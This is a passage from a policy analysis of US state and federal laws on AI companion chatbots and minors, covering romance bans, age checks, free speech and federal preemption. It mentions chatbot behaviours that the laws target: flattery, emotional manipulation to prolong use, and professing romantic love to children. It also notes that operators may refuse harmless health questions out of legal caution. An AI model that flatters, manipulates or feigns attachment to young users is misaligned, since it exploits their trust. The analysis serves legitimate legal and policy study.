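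As her words suggest, the bill bars simulated companionship of any kind. It also bars the chatbot from offering opinions framed as its own, flattering the user, or implying that it is a professional or an authority figure. The chatbot may not use personal information that the minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. An AI tutor that remembers why a boy finds algebra frightening and tells him he is improving might break several of these rules without expressing any affection. The Business Council of New York State warned that the bill would effectively ban minors from such tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

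The law also forbids outputs that "are, describe, or facilitate" sexually explicit conduct, so unlike SB 243 it covers text. But Congress wrote the federal definition of "sexually explicit conduct" with pictures in mind, so courts will have to decide how explicit a written description must be to meet it.

S9051B contains no reasonable-measures defense for a chatbot's outputs. An operator has some protection if it mistakes a minor for an adult, because the ban covers only users it actually knows to be minors and users whose age it has not checked by an approved method. It might also argue that a stray flirtatious line is a malfunction and not a "design feature", the phrase on which the definition depends. That argument is plausible, but the definition covers features that generate a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, and no court has yet interpreted the definition. *New York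 enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, said several categories were broadly worded or undefined.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an injured child cannot sue under it. The office can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the total could vary greatly depending on whether a court counts children, conversations or single messages.

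As signed, S9051B takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that one news report gave June 1 instead and that the Senate's page lists an approval memo for the bill. New York governors often use such memos to record changes legislators have promised to make in the next session, so the date and wording may still change.

### The other states

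*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve state laws in place by September 2026, before S9051B. Ten of them place extra duties on operators when the user is a minor. Nearly all of these duties are to take reasonable measures, usually against sexually explicit content, tricks that prolong use, and emotional manipulation. *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026) adds that most states' measures also cover romantic interactions.

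Washington's HB 2225 treats romance as a form of manipulation. Operators must take reasonable measures against techniques that draw a minor into an emotional relationship with the chatbot or prolong one, such as imitating a romantic partner or building romantic bonds. California's clause applies to any expression of romantic interest, whereas an operator in Washington could perhaps argue that a single love scene, which the user requested and then forgot, built no bond.

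Connecticut's SB 5 revives the approach that Newsom rejected. It forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" listed harmful interactions. The list is longer than those of the other states and includes offering mental-health services, with narrow exceptions. Any general assistant will discuss a teenager's anxiety if she brings it up, so an operator in Connecticut may have to restrict much more than romantic conversations.

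The table shows the remaining laws, with bill numbers from Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*.

| State and bill | In force | Chatbots covered | Treatment of minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 1263 | 2027 | Any that simulate human conversation | Extra safeguards; operator must make a commercially reasonable effort to estimate age |
| Georgia SB 540 | 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | Extra safeguards; age estimates only where proportionate to the risk of sexual content |
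| Hawaii SB 3001 | 2026 | Those that sustain a relationship, with no exemption for business tools | Extra safeguards |
| Idaho SB 1297, Iowa SF 2417, Nebraska LB 525 | 2027 | Any that simulate human conversation | Extra safeguards |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | Extra safeguards |
| Rhode Island SB 2195 | 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | Same rules as for adults |

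Arizona's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2311, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it in mid-2026.

### One teenager, three requests

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a general assistant her age and asks it to play her boyfriend. SB 243 permits this as long as the chatbot sends no sexual images and does not tell her to have sex. SB 1119 requires the operator to take reasonable measures to prevent it, and because the text includes the word "simulating," the requirement applies even if everyone knew it was a game. S9051B also forbids it, even if the boyfriend is a fictional character. Connecticut's law applies earlier, when the operator decides whether to let her use the chatbot at all. Its list is broad enough that it probably bars her from any chatbot capable of playing her boyfriend, though this is doubtful if the role-play is not sexual.

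Next she asks for help with a love story. SB 243 doesn't restrict the text, however explicit it is. SB 1119 forbids romantic interest "in the child", so two characters may fall in love with each other. It is unclear whether that still holds when she writes the heroine's lines in the first person and the chatbot writes the lover's. Much roleplay on companion apps takes this form, and a cautious operator will treat it the same way as the boyfriend request. New York's law also allows romance between characters, but not a scene that describes sexually explicit conduct. If the chatbot tells her that it loved the ending, it may break the rules on opinions and flattery. In Connecticut, an innocent story doesn't help the operator, because the law concerns what else the chatbot could do.

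SB 243 allows a chatbot to answer her question about contraception, because an explanation does not tell her to have sex. SB 1119 also allows it, unless the chatbot recommends a particular pill for her medical condition, which could count as an attempt to treat her. The better reading of "sexually explicit conduct" in New York's S9051B is that it covers graphic or lascivious material, not health advice. But S9051B has no exception for sex education, and on a hostile reading, explaining how to use a condom could "describe" or "facilitate" such conduct. An operator facing $25,000 per violation may therefore refuse to answer. Connecticut's law would affect the answer only if it kept her off the chatbot.

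### Rules in other countries

Governments elsewhere have tended to target sexual content or manipulation. In Australia, industry codes that the eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025 require providers of companion chatbots to protect children from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm. The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. To apply that rule to a chatbot boyfriend, a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the likely harm, which would be difficult given the existing research on teenagers.

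Britain's Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, requires services to keep children away from pornography. Parliament designed the act for social media and search engines, so a chatbot that talks privately with one user can fall outside many of its duties. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed requiring providers to obtain a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship. Like New York's law, the proposal treats companionship itself as the risk, but it would let guardians decide whether to allow it.

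## Age checks, free speech and federal law

A state ban on chatbot romance with minors works only if operators can identify which users are minors, courts let the state restrict what a chatbot says, and Congress does not override the law. Opponents have attacked the bans on all three points.

### Finding out who is a minor

California's SB 243 gives special protection only to users whom the operator knows to be minors. Such a rule never requires adults to prove their age, but it gives companies a reason not to ask. If a 13-year-old enters a false birth date and the company believes her, it can give her the adult product without breaking the rule.

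SB 1119 replaces this rule. Under the final text, reproduced by GovBuddy, an operator can either determine each user's age or give all users the protections meant for children. To determine age, it must first look for a signal from the user's device. From 2027, a parent who sets up a phone or computer for a child will be able to have it send apps the child's age bracket, one of four, according to the Assembly committee. The signal contains no name, and companies must treat it as the primary evidence of age. If there is no signal, the operator must use the standard in California's 2024 law on addictive social-media feeds, which calls for a reasonable determination that the user is not a minor.

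The signal depends on the age that someone enters when setting up the device. A teenager who sets up his own phone can pass as an adult, and so can a child who borrows a parent's laptop. But most adults will not have to show their face or a document to every chatbot company.

An operator can skip age checks if it applies the protections for minors to all users. It must then take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in anyone, and it can't lift the one-hour session limit for a user until it actually knows that the user is an adult. The maker of a homework assistant could accept these restrictions, but a company that sells AI girlfriends will have to check ages, because otherwise its adult customers would lose what they pay for.

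By contrast, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars an operator from giving anyone the forbidden features until it has used an accepted method to determine that the user is not a minor. Until the attorney general's rules on methods take effect, the operator must use a reasonable method that guards against evasion. It may rely on a user's own claim to be a minor, but not on a claim to be an adult.

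This rule should identify more children than California's, but it also burdens more adults. An adult who refuses an age check could lose access to a chatbot that retains information from one day to the next, such as the fact that she has diabetes.

### The privacy objection

The digital-rights group EFF argues that age checks linked to a person's real identity endanger privacy and anonymity. EFF was opposing the GUARD Act, a federal bill, but its argument also applies to any state law that leads operators to collect identity documents or bank details. Millions of Americans have no current government ID or no account at a major bank, and EFF expects others to give up a service rather than hand over such records. The privacy concern is especially reasonable for companion chatbots, because a leak could link a named person to conversations about sex or loneliness.

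New York's law addresses some of the privacy risk. An operator must offer more than one method of age assurance, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. A face scan meets that requirement because it needs no government ID, even though it is hardly anonymous. The operator must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires keeping it, and may not use it for anything else, but users have no way to confirm that a company deleted the scan. California's device signal carries less risk because an age bracket reveals little worth stealing.

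The loss of privacy from age checks also depends on what the state forbids. If a law bars only simulated romance for minors, an operator could limit age checks to adults who want a simulated partner. Under a law as broad as New York's, nearly every adult who wants a normal assistant has a reason to submit to an age check.

### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, so a court has to decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Character.AI raised a First Amendment defense when Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued the company. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway did not decide whether its chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' First Amendment rights. Her ruling does not bind other judges.

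The Assembly committee's staff went further in their analysis of SB 1119, arguing that a language model produces text piece by piece, without conveying a message that a person decided on in advance. They relied on the law professor Cass Sunstein, who compares an AI to a toaster, which has no right to free speech. They also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett suggested that the Constitution may protect an algorithm's choices less when no human made them. The staff concluded that a state can stop an AI that is "operating on its own".

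The toaster comparison leaves out the user's rights. A teenager may have a right to read a chatbot's story even though the chatbot has no right to tell it, and Sunstein himself accepts that restricting an AI's speech might violate people's rights. The staff also quoted Eugene Volokh and his coauthors' point that AI programs have no self to express. But those scholars were inclined to think that the First Amendment does protect AI output, mainly because of users' rights to listen and to speak. A state would be unwise to base its ban on the theory that chatbot output is not speech.

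The committee also argued that the bill covers "narrow specified abhorrent content" that a human adult would probably face legal liability for saying to a child. This is persuasive for encouraging suicide or soliciting sex, but the staff were analyzing the June version, which had no romance clause. A man who tells a 15-year-old that he loves her should alarm her parents, but saying so is not usually a crime.

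### Why sexual material is easier to ban than romance

If chatbot output is speech, a ban on sexual material has much stronger support in precedent. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who had sold magazines with nude pictures to a 16-year-old boy. Adults had a right to buy the magazines, but the Court let the state apply a broader definition of obscenity to sales to minors. It did not require scientific proof of harm.

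In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law that requires a website to verify its visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court reasoned that a state that may keep such material from minors may also require adults to prove their age to get it. It applied intermediate scrutiny, a test that a law can pass if it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to. A companion service that mainly offers erotic roleplay resembles the websites covered by the Texas law. A general assistant resembles them less, because sexual content is a small share of what its users see.

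The new chatbot laws don't follow *Ginsberg* closely. SB 1119 uses California's definition of obscenity for adults instead of the broader one that the state may apply to children. New York's law is too broad because it borrows a federal definition of sexually explicit conduct that makes no exception for work of serious value. It could cover a passage from a literary novel that a 17-year-old has a right to read.

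A ban on non-sexual romance has to contend with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court refused to treat violence as *Ginsberg* had treated sex, because the country had no tradition of keeping violent stories from children. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest and is no broader than necessary. California's studies did not persuade the Court because they showed at most a correlation between the games and small effects on behavior. The country has no tradition of keeping love stories from teenagers either, and researchers have studied chatbot romance far less than they had studied violent games by 2011.

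California can reply that, unlike a video game, which tells a story to anyone who buys it, a companion chatbot tells a particular child that it loves her. SB 1119 does not cover romances between fictional characters, so it is narrower than the law in *Brown*. The state could also argue that a company misleads children to keep them as customers when its chatbot professes love, and governments have wide power to regulate deceptive selling.

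That argument works for a chatbot that claims to have real feelings, but it works badly for a scene that a 16-year-old asked for and understands as fiction, which the clause also covers. A court would probably also ask why parents, who can change the law's time limits, can't waive its romance clause. The clause would be easier to defend if it covered only declarations that the user did not request or might take as sincere.

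A recent social media case suggests that judges will separate rules about design from rules about content. The trade group NetChoice challenged California's law on addictive feeds, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, largely refused to block it. But the court blocked a provision on displaying the number of "likes", which it treated as a restriction on content. A ban on chatbots expressing love is plainly about content, though a limit on session length looks more like the rules on feeds.

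### What the industry asked for and what it got

According to the Assembly committee, TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, complained that California was legislating again before anyone could tell whether SB 243 worked. Companies would have faced two sets of rules on notices to minors, suicide protocols and sexual content, and an injured child could have sued under both laws. The final text removes much of the overlap by deleting SB 243's duties toward known minors. That deletion also created the six-month gap in 2027.

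A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to annual audits, a yearly risk assessment for each product and punitive damages. It won concessions on all three. The version in GovBuddy generally requires an audit every two years, accepts one risk assessment for a set of similar chatbots and no longer lists punitive damages among the remedies. The coalition had also called the ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses subjective. Legislators replaced it with a ban on praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is not much clearer. They kept the ban on attempting to diagnose or treat a child, though the coalition had warned that it could cover ordinary, well-meant answers.

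Legislators also kept the default time limits, although TechNet objected that they would apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. This is one of the industry's better points. A student whose parents never link an account will lose access to the assistant after an hour, even if she spent that hour studying chemistry.

This dispute was barely about romance, and some of the bill's sympathizers pushed for a broader ban. A teachers' union wanted the state to forbid chatbots from simulating "emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship" with children, and two child-advocacy groups wanted California to borrow from New York's bill. The committee suggested that Padilla consider it. The final law has no general ban on simulated friendship.

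In New York, the Business Council warned of a de facto ban on AI tools for minors. The New York State Senate text exempts chatbots that offer only customer service, research or technical help, if they cannot respond on other topics. A program that can discuss only algebra might qualify, but a general assistant would not, so the exemption only partly addresses the Business Council's concern.

Companies have also tried to shape the definitions. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. Exempting general assistants from a romance ban would be hard to justify, because teenagers already use ChatGPT for romantic roleplay.

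*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from a technology-policy think tank, opposes age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. It recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls accommodate differences between families, but they don't protect a child whose parents never turn them on.

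### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state law, but the president cannot do so alone. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave "otherwise lawful" state child safety laws in place.

That exception limits what the advisers may propose, but it does not bind Congress or expressly stop the Justice Department from suing over a chatbot law. The order also does not define child safety. A romance clause for minors would surely qualify, but a company could argue that New York's law goes further because it also regulates chatbots for adults who have not proved their age. Even so, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI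 six months after the president's warning.

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for a federal age-verification requirement, the Kids Online Safety Act and a law against unauthorized digital replicas. The same month, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as covering state laws on AI development. A state law on what a finished chatbot may say to a child would have a good chance of remaining in force under that wording.

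*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws, imposed a duty of care on companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. By December, the main proposals had moved away from overriding state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major bills on advanced AI, including one from Trahan, none of which would override stronger state laws.

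### The GUARD Act and its rivals

The most far-reaching federal bill on minors and companion chatbots is Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act. In September 2025, Hawley chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing where Adam Raine's father, the mother who testified as "Jane Doe" and Megan Garcia described what had happened to their children. He introduced the bill six weeks later. The full committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on May 11 but still needed votes in both chambers.

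The amended text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would bar minors from AI companions altogether. It defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. The chatbot must also show persistent affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona while presenting itself as a character or social being. Operators would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults. The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it describes sexually explicit conduct to minors in an erotic way, with fines of up to $250,000 per offense.

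Civil-liberties and privacy groups have called the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. EFF fears that a customer-service chatbot that responds kindly to a frustrated caller could count as a companion. This is unlikely because the bill excludes programs that cannot respond outside a narrow purpose. EFF's objection on behalf of parents is stronger. Under the bill, a deployed soldier could not set up a persistent AI storyteller for his young child, and a family could not let an isolated teenager practice conversation with a companion. EFF also criticized the original bill for not allowing parental consent or appeals of wrong age estimates, and the amended version allows neither.

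Other bills would intervene less. Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed a general framework for safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

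The two chambers have also disagreed about children's online safety more broadly. The House overwhelmingly passed a package of bills on June 29, 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Several senators called the package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Senators instead advanced other measures, including the CHATBOT Act (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). Mullin (2026) objects to that bill on behalf of EFF in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

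### One national rule or many state rules

Companies have a fair complaint about the number of state rules. Gluck and Fryc count nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. An operator that wants one national product may have to build it to meet the strictest state's rules, so New York's legislators could end up deciding what a teenager in Ohio can use.

The GUARD Act would not remove these differences, because it preserves any state law "at least as protective" as itself. California's law might not meet that test, since it lets minors use companions within limits. But the bill does not expressly override weaker state laws, and an operator could obey both by barring minors from companions. California's romance clause would still matter for a general assistant that plays a single love scene without simulating a lasting relationship.

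The case for a national rule is strongest for age assurance. Phones and apps work the same way in every state, and one well-designed age signal would spare adults from proving their age repeatedly. The case is weaker for the list of forbidden outputs, because nobody yet knows whether a ban on romance protects teenagers better than time limits or a ban on companion chatbots. Different state laws could help answer that, but only if researchers can see the results. The June version of SB 1119 would have given researchers access to anonymized audit data. The final law omits that provision and keeps the full audit reports confidential.
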